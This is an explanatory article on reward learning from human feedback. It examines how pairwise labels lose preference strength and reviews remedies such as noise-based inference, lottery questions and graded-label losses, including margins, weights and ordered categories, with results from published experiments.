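# Recovering preference strength from costly feedback rather than binary comparisons

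## What does a pairwise label leave out?

In reward learning, a machine learning system uses human feedback to infer a function that scores how good an output or behaviour is. Developers use it when they can recognise good work but cannot write a formula for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg.

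The feedback is usually a pairwise label, where a person looks at two outputs and marks the better one. The label records which output the person preferred, but not how strongly. A reader who finds one answer slightly better worded gives the same label as a reader who has spotted a dangerous error in the other.

One possible remedy is costly feedback, which requires the sender to give up something, such as money, effort, time or part of a limited budget. The hope is that people will give up more for what matters more to them, so the amount they give up will show how strong their preference is.

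### From a click to a trained model

Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The viewers marked the clip they preferred. One neural network learned to predict these choices, and a second learned to act in ways that the first scored highly. With 900 comparisons, in less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, although nobody had written a scoring rule for them.

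This recipe is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), mostly in connection with language models. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) splits it into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model, and optimising the language model against that reward model.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two responses at every turn. They picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there.

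The reward model is a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward. Nobody ever supplies the right number. The training data contain only choices, so the designers need an assumption that connects numbers to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and the formula depends only on the difference between them. If the rewards are equal, A has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point raises that to 73%, and a lead of three raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the network to make people's choices as probable as possible, by minimising a sum with one term, −log P(winner beats loser), for each label. That term does not include how much better the winner was.

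In the third step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers with higher scores. Developers subtract a penalty from the score for drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward model is reliable only on text like its training data.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a shortcut that does away with the separate reward model and with reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a mathematical fact about the third step. The language model that best balances reward against drift multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The relation also runs backwards, so that any language model implies a reward for each answer:

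r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

In this formula, π(y|x) is the probability that the new model gives answer y to prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is that probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the drift penalty. The last term, Z(x), takes a lot of computation, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two answers to one prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Developers can therefore train the language model directly on the labelled pairs.

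DPO gives a pair more weight when the model currently ranks the two answers the wrong way round. Because this weight depends on the model's error, a weak human preference can receive as much weight as a strong one.

RLHF and DPO are only some of the methods developers use to refine language models today. When a computer can check the result, such as a mathematics answer or a program that has to pass a test, developers can reward correctness directly. In *Lecture 8*, part of a course on these methods, Lambert says that preferences are for cases with no right answer, such as which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder.

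### Order and size

In economics, an option's utility is a number representing how good it is for a person. Preference strength is the difference in utility between two options. Data are ordinal if they give only an order, and cardinal if the sizes of the differences are also meaningful. In a race, the placings are ordinal, while the finishing times are cardinal because they also show how far ahead the winner was.

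Cardinal utility has no natural zero or unit. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) show which changes to the scores matter when choosing between language models. Adding 1,000 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes no decision, and neither does doubling every score on every prompt. Doubling the scores on a single prompt does change decisions, because that prompt now matters more relative to the rest. Pairwise labels don't capture this change, because they record only which answer is better, not by how much.

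The idea that people have stable utilities is an assumption. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, traced to Jeremy Bentham the idea that all preferences can be quantified, and noted that a minority of economists think preferences, if they exist, are prohibitively hard to measure. Preferences also drift over time. But these doubts apply to binary labels too, because fitting a reward model already means putting a person's preferences on a single numerical scale.

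### Three prompts, two models

Whitfill and Slocum illustrated the problem with an invented case. A developer has to choose between two models, A and B, which differ on three prompts. On a medical question, A avoids a dangerous error that B makes, which is worth 100 units of utility. On each of the other two prompts, B has better style, which is worth 0.2 units.

| Prompt | Better model | Difference in utility | Pairwise label |
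|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question | A | 100 | A wins |
| First style prompt | B | 0.2 | B wins |
| Second style prompt | B | 0.2 | B wins |
| All three together | A | 99.6 | B wins two of three |

A developer who counts wins picks B, even though A has the higher total utility by 100 − 0.4 = 99.6 units. The developer can't detect this mistake from the labels, because the same three labels would appear if the medical point were minor and the two style points were serious.

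The sum counts each prompt once. If users ask style questions much more often than medical ones, the sum should weight prompts by how often they occur. At 0.2 units each, it takes 500 style improvements to balance one medical error of 100 units. Frequencies are easy to get from usage logs, but pairwise labels don't record the 100 or the 0.2. Whitfill and Slocum also proved that no algorithm can make up for this missing information in every case.

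### When the missing strength changes the decision

The example depends on the developer having to choose between the medical fix and the better style. If a third model had both, the developer could pick it from preference order alone. Training often doesn't produce such a model, because one network has to serve every prompt and the drift penalty limits how far it can move. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples through a DPO run and found that 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with, although the overall loss fell. This is consistent with training giving up some prompts to gain on others, but it doesn't prove it, since some of those examples might have got worse even if training could have reached a model that improved on all of them.

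Preference strength also matters when outcomes are uncertain. A patient might prefer a full recovery to a lingering cough, and the cough to a severe reaction. That ranking is not enough to decide whether to take a drug that usually cures but sometimes causes the reaction. The decision also depends on how likely the reaction is and how much worse it is than the cough. Casper and colleagues gave a numerical example in which evaluators always value actions of type A at 1. They value actions of type B at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the other 60%, because they overlook the benefit. A wins 60% of the comparisons, even though B has an average value of 4 and A has an average of 1. They concluded that comparisons lead to policies with high median performance rather than high average performance.

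Disagreement between people raises the same difficulty. If two users slightly prefer a short answer and a third, who is blind, badly needs the longer one that describes the picture, the short answer wins two votes to one. Labelers often disagree. Casper and colleagues cited agreement rates between 63% and 77% from three well-known projects, and pointed out that current methods treat such differences as noise, so the majority wins. Knowing the strength of each person's preferences would help, but adding them up also requires choosing a common unit. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten changes none of that person's choices, but it changes the total across people.

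Preference strength is also irrelevant to many decisions. If one person wants one answer to one prompt, and can see what both candidates are like, the better candidate is the one to give, whether it is better by 0.2 or by 100. For example, a system that drafts several answers and shows the user the best one needs only their order.

### Why the field settled on binary labels

Speed was one reason for using pairwise labels. Contractors working for Christiano and colleagues averaged three to five seconds per comparison, and the team estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage.

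The team chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Casper and colleagues later listed the problems with scores in more detail: people calibrate them poorly, annotators use the scale differently, the order of examples biases the results, and scoring takes more mental effort than comparing. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) also credited comparisons with less bias and inconsistency than ratings, but noted that each comparison conveys relatively little information.

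Exact scores can be hard to learn from even without human error, so richer feedback does not necessarily produce a better model. In one test, Christiano and colleagues replaced the human raters with a program that knew the true reward. On the simulated robotics tasks, learning from comparisons still worked much better than learning from the exact scores, probably because the rewards varied so much in scale that the scores were hard to predict. On the Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

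Most of these objections are to scoring a single output in isolation. They apply less to asking how much better A is than B, which is still a comparison. Some developers have collected such judgments. Bai and colleagues, for example, let workers indicate how strong a preference was, but then dropped the comparisons with the weakest available preference and treated all the others as binary and of equal weight. Lambert reports that almost everyone still trains on pairs reduced to a winner and a loser, and calls the pairwise comparison "a convention, not a law". Whether training on the graded labels would have helped is an empirical question.

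### The cost of deciding and the cost of sending

A pairwise click takes the labeler about the same few seconds whether the preference is weak or strong. Feedback whose cost varies could hold more information about preference strength, but it involves two different costs, which can suggest opposite conclusions about that strength.

If someone needs a lot of time and thought to work out which option they prefer, that suggests the preference is weak. For example, a diner who hesitates for five minutes between the fish and the pasta probably likes them about equally.

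The cost of sending is what a person gives up to communicate a preference they have already formed. Suppose a customer quickly sees that her new kettle is faulty, then drives forty minutes to return it. The trip shows that she valued a working kettle or a refund at least as much as what she gave up to make the drive. A high cost of sending suggests a strong preference, provided that the sender was free not to bother.

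Hesitation and effort are easy to confuse because both can appear in a log as time. A labeler who spends ten minutes on a pair of answers may be torn between near-equals, or may be writing a careful correction to an answer that alarmed him. A system that treated every extra minute as evidence of a stronger preference would overestimate the hesitant labeler's preference.

Accurately measuring what people give up to send feedback doesn't settle how a learner should use that measure, or whose preferences gain weight as a result. Forty minutes of driving is a bigger sacrifice for someone who loses wages than for someone with a free afternoon, and the same sum of money is a bigger sacrifice for a poor person than for a rich one. Even if an auction reveals exactly what each bidder is willing to pay for a painting, the richest bidder can still win it over someone who wants it more.

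## Can preference strength be recovered from binary choices alone?

A single label shows only which answer the labeler chose, but the pattern across many thousands of labels might reveal preference strength. Whether it does depends largely on how people make mistakes. If every label matches the labeler's preference, Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility theorem rules out recovering strength in general. But if people make more mistakes when two answers are close in value, the frequency of those mistakes gives some information about preference strength.

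### The impossibility theorem

Suppose a developer can release one of two models, which differ on two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to the first prompt, and Model 2 to the second. Ana and Ben agree on this but disagree about which prompt matters. The table shows what each gains or loses if the developer releases Model 1 instead of Model 2.

| | First prompt | Second prompt | Total | Wants |
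|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +100 | −1 | +99 | Model 1 |
| Ben | +1 | −100 | −99 | Model 2 |

Ana and Ben both label Model 1 the winner on the first prompt and Model 2 the winner on the second. An algorithm that uses only these labels gets the same input in both cases, so it picks the same model for both people, which is wrong for one of them. Collecting the same labels again doesn't help, and neither does a larger network. Choosing a model by coin toss would be right half the time for each of them.

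This is Whitfill and Slocum's entire proof, with numbers added. They prove that no algorithm using only ordinal labels, however many it has, can pick the most preferred available model for every possible preference and every set of available models. The algorithm fails even though it has to serve only one person, the developer, because it can't determine whether the developer is like Ana or like Ben. The result therefore doesn't depend on people disagreeing with each other.

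The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show how often an algorithm would choose wrongly in practice. It also assumes that labels never contradict the preference behind them.

### How mistakes can reveal strength

Real labelers are inconsistent. Suppose Ana could judge the same pair of answers many times without remembering her earlier verdicts, and picked A in a share p of them. The Bradley–Terry formula then runs backwards, from choices to rewards:

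r(A) − r(B) = log(p / (1 − p))

The right-hand side is called the log-odds. If Ana picks A 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 and the log-odds are 1.1. If she picks A 99% of the time, the odds are 99 to 1 and the log-odds are 4.6. On this model, the difference is about four times as large in the second case, even though every label was binary.

Preference strength can be recovered from binary choices only up to scale. A person's log-odds of choosing A over B equal β × (u(A) − u(B)), where u is utility and β is the rationality coefficient, which measures how closely choices follow utilities. (This is not the β in the DPO formula, which sets the drift penalty.) Choices reveal only the product, so a careful person with mild preferences can look the same as a careless person with strong ones. This is harmless for one person with one β, because doubling every utility difference changes no decision.

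*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how far unlimited data of different kinds can determine a reward function. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) applies this result to noisy comparisons. If choices follow the logistic formula with a known β, the full set of choice probabilities determines the total reward of every sequence of events up to an added constant, which is enough to determine the best policy.

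Noise therefore makes it possible to tell Ana from Ben. When β = 1, Ana almost never makes a mistake on the first prompt but picks the worse answer on the second 27% of the time, and Ben does the reverse. But the method works only where people sometimes make mistakes. A difference of 10 units produces about one mistake in 22,000 choices, and a difference of 100 produces one in about 10⁴³. No realistic dataset would be enough to distinguish the two. If a labeler never made mistakes, the impossibility theorem would again apply in full.

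### Learning from one label per pair

As Whitfill and Slocum pointed out, preference datasets typically have only one comparison for each pair of answers, and one label can't show how often one answer would be chosen over the other.

A reward model can partly recover preference strength from binary choices by pooling similar pairs. Suppose 1,000 pairs each contain one answer with a worked example and one without, and labelers prefer the worked example in 750 of them. If the network can't otherwise distinguish the pairs, it has to give the worked example the same reward advantage in all of them. The training loss is lowest when the predicted win rate matches the observed 75%, so the network learns an advantage of 1.1. If labelers had preferred the worked example in 990 pairs, it would have learned an advantage of 4.6.

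*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025), a paper on learning preference strength from signals such as response times, explains in an appendix why pooling information across pairs is essential. If a network could treat every pair separately, it could keep lowering its loss by pushing each winner's score further above the loser's indefinitely. Neural networks tend to give similar scores to similar inputs, which keeps the differences finite and makes them meaningful.

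Using one score per answer also makes the predicted odds for different pairs depend on each other. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C at 3 to 1, the model must predict that A beats C at 9 to 1, or 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared A with C.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested whether preference strength can be recovered from binary choices, using artificial data with known utilities. The sizes of the utility differences learned by an ordinary Bradley–Terry model were consistently positively correlated with the true sizes. One of their datasets had no labeling mistakes, so at least there the information must have come from the structure of the shared scoring function and not from choice frequencies. They described strength learned this way as indirect and often weak or noisy.

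If people compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data provide no basis for comparing preference strength across the two. This is a serious limitation for language models, because labelers normally compare answers to the same prompt, while training has to trade one prompt off against another. The Bradley–Terry model makes preferences comparable across prompts by assuming the same β everywhere. If labelers are twice as consistent about code as about poetry, equally important improvements will look twice as large in code.

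### Obvious differences and important ones

Whitfill and Slocum objected to inferring preference strength from choice frequencies at all. If one pair of answers differs only by an obvious spelling mistake, and another pair consists of a sound medical answer and dangerous advice, labelers would reject the worse answer nearly every time in both cases. The Bradley–Terry model would therefore treat the spelling mistake and the dangerous advice as equally bad.

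Economic experiments support the objection. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) argued that a comparison is hard when it forces people to weigh advantages against disadvantages. A phone plan at $11 a month plus $3.45 per gigabyte is easy to compare with one at $10.95 plus $4.45, because the monthly fees are nearly the same and the second plan charges a dollar more per gigabyte. A plan at $32 plus $1.60 is harder to compare with either. In their model, choices depend on the difference in value divided by a measure of how dissimilar the options are, and comparisons are easiest when one option is better in some respect and worse in none.

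A lone spelling mistake fits that description, however little it matters. In data on choices between products, lotteries and delayed payments, people facing the hardest trade-offs were 15 percentage points more likely to change their answer when asked the same question again than people facing the easiest. Near-indifference between the options didn't fully explain the gap.

The error can also go the other way. A fluent answer with a subtle but dangerous flaw might win half its comparisons because few labelers notice the flaw. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, called such comparisons "hard because hidden", as opposed to "hard because close", and described both with one equation:

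log-odds = default + attention × difference in reward

Xing proved that choice probabilities alone can't separate reward, attention and defaults. Attention measures how much of the real difference in reward affects the choice, and defaults include habits such as favouring a familiar format. Log-odds of 0.4 could come from a difference of 0.4 that people fully notice, or from a difference of 8 that they barely notice, with attention at 0.05. Neither more labels of the same kind nor a better network helps to distinguish these cases.

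Attention varies a lot even in simple tasks. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The log-odds of a correct answer rose six times as steeply with the true difference for the most sensitive participant as for the least. At the smallest difference in the experiment, the most sensitive participant would be right about 94% of the time and the least sensitive about 61%. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how large the difference was. These were judgments of fact rather than preference, but this had the advantage that the experimenters knew the correct answers.

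Uneven attention can even put answers in the wrong order. In one of Xing's examples, three answers, A, B and C, have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, while B beats C 88% of the time because the flaw in C is easy to see next to B. The majority prefers the better answer in every pair, yet a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these frequencies ranks B above A, because B's 88% win rate against C raises its score by more than its 40% win rate against A lowers it.

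Real votes show a milder version of this inconsistency. Xing tested 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous language models, and found that no single score per model could account for the win rates. The misfit was small, at 0.0034 bits per comparison, and might reflect differences between users and prompts instead of attention. A single score per model can therefore predict votes quite well, but that doesn't show that the gaps between scores measure importance.

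### When people disagree

Most datasets pool choices from many people, so a 60% win rate for A may mean only that 60% of people prefer A.

Suppose 60% of labelers prefer A by 1 unit and the other 40% prefer B by 5 units, on a common scale. If everyone labels without error, A wins 60% of comparisons. But B is better on average, by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 units.

Some noise in people's choices would help recover preference strength. With β at 1, the people who mildly prefer A choose it only 73% of the time, while the people who strongly prefer B almost always choose B, so B wins 56% of all comparisons. With β at 5, even the people who mildly prefer A choose it 99% of the time, and A is back to winning 60% of comparisons.

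Noise only partly solves the problem, though. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explained that unless choice probabilities rise linearly with utility differences, two populations can have the same win rate but different average utilities. With β at 1, for example, a population in which everyone is indifferent splits 50–50 between A and B. A population in which 68% prefer A by 1 unit and 32% prefer B by 5 also splits about 50–50, although B's average utility is about 0.9 units higher.

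Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, used the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the labeler's identity or instructions. They imagined a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their labels teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out, which slightly improves the service for most users but badly hurts those who need the money.

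With unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, a Bradley–Terry reward model provably ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others. This is because, at the lowest loss, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate. A higher score always means a higher average predicted win rate, so ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count.

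The Borda count explains the reversal in Xing's example. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival, for an average of 60%. B wins 40% against A and 88% against C, for an average of 64%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also found that the Borda ranking matches average utility when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation, independently, to every answer. The two can differ in cases like the Pell Grant, where one answer matters a great deal to a few people. They proved that no method can always recover average utility from binary comparisons. The Borda count tends to give extreme utilities less weight than a plain average would. This hurts the low-income students, but the researchers warned that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too.

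Hidden context also affects real training data. Bai and colleagues collected some labels by asking which answer was more helpful and others by asking which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer in 4% of cases, compared with 25% for a model trained on both sets without being told which was which.

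Developers sometimes take a majority vote among labelers before fitting the reward model. Halpern and colleagues noted that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majorities they win. In Xing's example, this would put A back in first place. But majority voting also discards the win rates, along with any information about preference strength that the noise contained.

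### How much average utility can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the damage with a quantity called distortion. This is the best average utility any allowed policy could achieve divided by the average utility a training method achieves, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means people might get only half the utility they could have had.

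In their model, each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a shared β. If each person gives only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many possible answers. For large β this is about β/2.

For example, let β be 5, and suppose one answer is worth 1 to a fifth of the population and 0 to everyone else, while every other answer is worth 0 to that fifth and 0.1 to everyone else. The minority almost always picks its favourite, and the majority chooses the other answers only slightly more often, so every pair of answers splits almost exactly 50–50. You can't tell from the labels that one answer is special, although its average utility is 0.20 and the others' is 0.08.

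Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee on average utility. It treats training as a game between two policies, where a policy wins if people prefer its answer, rather than compressing comparisons into one score per answer. It looks for a policy that no rival can beat more than half the time on average. One of those rivals is the policy with the highest average utility, so the policy Nash learning finds can't fall too far behind it.

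RLHF and DPO do worse than the Nash method. If nothing limits how far the model can drift from its starting point, their distortion is at least about β and at most the square of the Nash method's figure.

| β | Chance of picking the better answer when the difference is 1 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper limit for RLHF and DPO, no drift limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
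| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

With a drift limit, the distortion of RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with β, and it is unbounded for some ways of choosing which pairs people compare. The reward model fits the most common comparisons best, but the drift limit can force a choice between two answers that people rarely compared with each other, whose scores may be badly wrong.

These are worst cases, and they don't predict how much an ordinary chatbot loses. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extended the Nash guarantee to every group in a list at once. Their method uses what a system knows about its users to give different groups different answers. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08 with their method, compared with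 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

The table's figures assume unlimited data, so the lower distortion at low β does not mean that careless labelers are better. When β is close to zero, labels are almost random, and a learner needs a huge number of them to find the signal.

Recording who gave each label is another way to get more information from binary choices. If each person answers only once, an indifferent population looks the same as one evenly split between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues reported that two comparisons per person are enough to work out the full mix of preferences, under some conditions on how preferences vary.

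### Choices between lotteries

Binary choices between lotteries can be used to measure cardinal utility without relying on mistakes. A lottery here is an option whose possible outcomes have known probabilities.

Take the patient with the lingering cough again. Set the utility of a full recovery at 1 and of a severe reaction at 0. Then offer a choice between keeping the cough for certain and taking a drug that brings recovery with probability p and the reaction otherwise. If the patient refuses the drug at 85%, accepts it at 95%, and can't decide at 90%, then the cough has a utility of 0.9:

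u(cough) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

The drop from the cough to the reaction is therefore nine times as large as the drop from recovery to the cough. Each answer was binary, and if each question halves the remaining range, seven questions are enough to find p to within one percentage point.

Lottery choices could also settle trade-offs between prompts, and Whitfill and Slocum suggested them as future work. In their medical example, avoiding a dangerous error was worth 100 units and a style improvement 0.2. A labeler could choose between a guaranteed style improvement and some chance of avoiding the error. The labeler should be indifferent when that chance is 0.2 / 100, or 1 in 500.

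This is demanding for annotators, who have to imagine outcomes they may never see, judge a chance of 1 in 500, and answer several questions where they now answer one. They also have to weigh outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, which people often don't do. Shubatt and Yang found that the apparent bias depends on the format of the question. People seemed to give small probabilities too much weight when they named the certain sum worth as much as a lottery, but too little when they named the probability that would make a lottery worth as much as a certain sum. A developer could therefore get different utilities from the same person by changing the format.

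In Shubatt and Yang's model, these distortions arise when people value an option against a whole list of prices or probabilities, while a single choice between two options is noisy but unbiased. That favours asking separate binary questions, though an early mistake would put later questions in the wrong part of the range.

A simpler option is to ask people directly whether a preference is strong or weak. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) describes this as often easier than reporting exact utilities. Many preference datasets already include such answers.

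## Do graded labels help when reward models are trained?

Graded labels usually help a little. An annotator who gives a graded label picks the better answer and states how much better it is, for example "slightly better" or "much better". Reward models trained on these grades tend to rank answers somewhat more accurately than models trained only on the choices. The best way to use the grades differs from one experiment to the next.

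### How annotators state strength

Most scales have a few named levels. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a language model, annotators chose between two answers and then labelled the winner "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA (2024) used a scale from −3, where the first answer is much better, to 3, where the second is much better. They left out zero so that annotators would look for small differences instead of calling the answers equal.

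Three to five people graded nearly every pair. The team kept the three grades closest to each other and used their rounded average as the label. It dropped 10% of pairs because even these three grades spanned more than two points, and 22% because the average rounded to zero. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.49 before this cleaning to 0.88 after it, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but some increase was inevitable because the cleaning removed disagreements.

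A slider replaces the named levels with a continuous range. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde et al., 2021), people used a slider to show how much they preferred one robot movement to another. In simulations and two user studies, the robot learned more effectively from the slider than from simple choices between two movements. A slider allows finer ratings, but two people can still mark the same strength of preference at different points.

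### From a grade to a loss

Let d be the reward gap, the winner's reward minus the loser's. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of the annotator's choice is σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^−d). The usual loss for a pair is −log σ(d), which does not depend on the grade. Developers have changed this loss in four main ways.

Meta subtracted a margin m from the reward gap d, so the loss became −log σ(d − m). Stronger preferences got larger margins, such as 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four levels.

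Wang and colleagues instead multiplied the loss by the grade m, which is between 1 and 3, to give −m log σ(d). This has the same effect as putting a "much better" pair in the data three times.

A soft label turns the grade into a probability p that the chosen answer is better, for example 95% for "significantly better" and 75% for "slightly better". The loss is −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d).

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) objected that developers pick all these numbers by hand and that none of the formulas comes from a model of how people choose a grade. In its model, an annotator perceives the reward gap d with some random error and reports the level that the perceived gap falls into. Training fits the thresholds between levels along with the rewards. If "slightly better" covers perceived gaps from a to b, the probability of that label is σ(b − d) −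 σ(a − d), and the loss is the negative log of that probability. Training also needs a penalty on large thresholds, because otherwise, once the model puts every pair in the right level, training could keep lowering the loss by scaling up the rewards and thresholds together.

This method suits labels with a few ordered levels. If annotators gave amounts of money, a developer could use regression to fit the reward gap directly to the amount.

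The table compares the losses for one pair with a reward gap of 1. The thresholds in the last row, 0.5 and 2, are invented.

| Loss | Formula | Loss when d = 1 | Gap with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −log σ(d) | 0.31 | None, larger is always better |
| Margin of 1 | −log σ(d − 1) | 0.69 | None, larger is always better |
| Weight of 3 | −3 log σ(d) | 0.94 | None, larger is always better |
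| Soft label of 75% | −0.75 log σ(d) − 0.25 log σ(−d) | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| Ordered categories, "slightly better" | −log(σ(2 − d) − σ(0.5 − d)) | 1.04 | 1.25 |

Margins and weights both raise the loss, but with a margin, "much better" means that the rewards of the two answers should be further apart, while with a weight it means that the pair's order is more important to get right than the order of other pairs. At a gap in reward of 4, a pair with a margin of 3 still has a loss of 0.31, the same as an ungraded pair with a gap of 1, so training keeps widening the gap. A pair with a weight of 3 has a loss of only 0.05 at the same gap and little further effect on training.

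With margins or weights, a larger reward gap always lowers the loss, even for a pair marked "slightly better". With soft labels or ordered categories, the loss is lowest at a particular gap and rises beyond it. If the "slightly better" pair in the last row reached a gap of 5, its loss would be 3.3. An annotator who says "slightly better" is also saying that the answers are close. Soft labels and ordered categories use this information, but margins and weights don't.

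### A mild majority and a strong minority

The choice of loss can also determine whose preferences the reward model favours. In the earlier example of 1,000 similar pairs, 750 labels favoured the answer with a worked example, and the model learned a reward advantage of 1.1 for it. Suppose those 750 labels are "slightly better" (grade 1) and the 250 favouring the other answer are "much better" (grade 3).

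With weights, the two sides balance exactly (750 × 1 = 250 × 3), so the model learns no advantage for either kind of answer. With margins of 1 and 3, it learns an advantage of 1.7 for worked examples, which is more than it learned without grades. This happens because a margin can increase a pair's pull on the rewards only up to a fixed limit, so 250 pairs can't outpull 750 however large their margins are. Soft labels of 75% and 95% give an advantage of 0.3.

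In this simple case, the weighted loss favours the side with the larger total of grades. That suits a developer who wants the highest average utility, provided that a grade of 3 means three times as much as a grade of 1 and that grades mean the same for everyone. Weighting also gives the most influence to people who exaggerate.

### Margins against weights

Wang and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on the same 6,766 pairs with three losses, then tested the models on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs where one answer is known to be better.

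| Starting point | Plain | Margin | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language model | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Model that had already learned to predict ratings of single answers | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

Weighting the loss by the grades gave the best score both times, about one point above the plain loss. In the first row, the gain came from safety questions and hard chat questions, while the reasoning score fell from 97.9 to 96.0. A model trained only on ratings of single answers scored 93.0. So the grades helped, but graded comparisons had no clear advantage over carefully collected ratings.

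The benefit almost disappeared when the team used the grades to train a language model directly with DPO. On Arena Hard, a test of chatbot answers, the plain, margin and weighted versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with a margin of error of about 3 points. NVIDIA still used the weighted loss to train the reward models in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), its next dataset of this kind.

Afsharrad and colleagues ran a broader comparison in 12 settings, combining three smaller language models, two datasets and two benchmarks. The ordered-category loss, with the same thresholds in both directions, had the highest overall score in 7 of them. Weights beat margins in 7 settings and lost in 5, so the ranking from HelpSteer2 was not consistent across settings.

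In the one setting where the two losses were compared, the reward model trained with the ordered-category loss made 282 errors on RewardBench, down from 433 with the plain loss. The average size of an error, measured as the reward gap in favour of the wrong answer, fell from 3.8 to 0.5. Some of this drop in size may only reflect smaller rewards overall, because the penalty on large thresholds tends to shrink the whole reward scale.

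Ranking accuracy doesn't show whether a model has learned preference strength, so Afsharrad and colleagues also had their model predict the grades of 448 held-out pairs. It was exactly right for 30% and within one level for 73%. Models trained with margins, weights or soft labels, with thresholds fitted afterwards, reached at most 16% and 49%.

Grades may matter less when there is more data. In 2023, Meta found that margins could make its helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs with clear differences. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta later dropped the margin because the improvement had shrunk as the data grew. Annotators still graded preference strength on four levels, but Meta used the grades to choose training pairs. It kept only pairs marked "significantly better" or "better", which is a crude form of weighting that gives strong preferences a weight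 of one and weak ones a weight of zero.

### Asking which preference is stronger

Annotators could also compare two preferences with each other. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, proposed asking whether A beats B by more than C beats D. If it does, then

r(A) − r(B) > r(C) − r(D)

and training uses the model's current gap between C and D as the margin for A over B. The developer doesn't have to choose a number for each level, and the margins can take any value instead of three or four.

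The two pairs can come from different prompts, so a labeler could state directly whether a medical correction matters more than a better style.

The team tested the idea with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored by AI models. They then used a separate reward model to measure how often each new model's answers beat those from ordinary DPO.

| Training method | Win rate, strength from AI scores | Win rate, 5,000 pairs, strength comparisons by GPT-4.1-mini |
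|---|---|---|
| Same margin for every pair | 54.9% | 53.1% |
| Margin from score difference | 61.3% | 56.9% |
| Weight from score difference | 53.7% | 50.7% |
| Comparing preferences | 62.4% | 62.2% |

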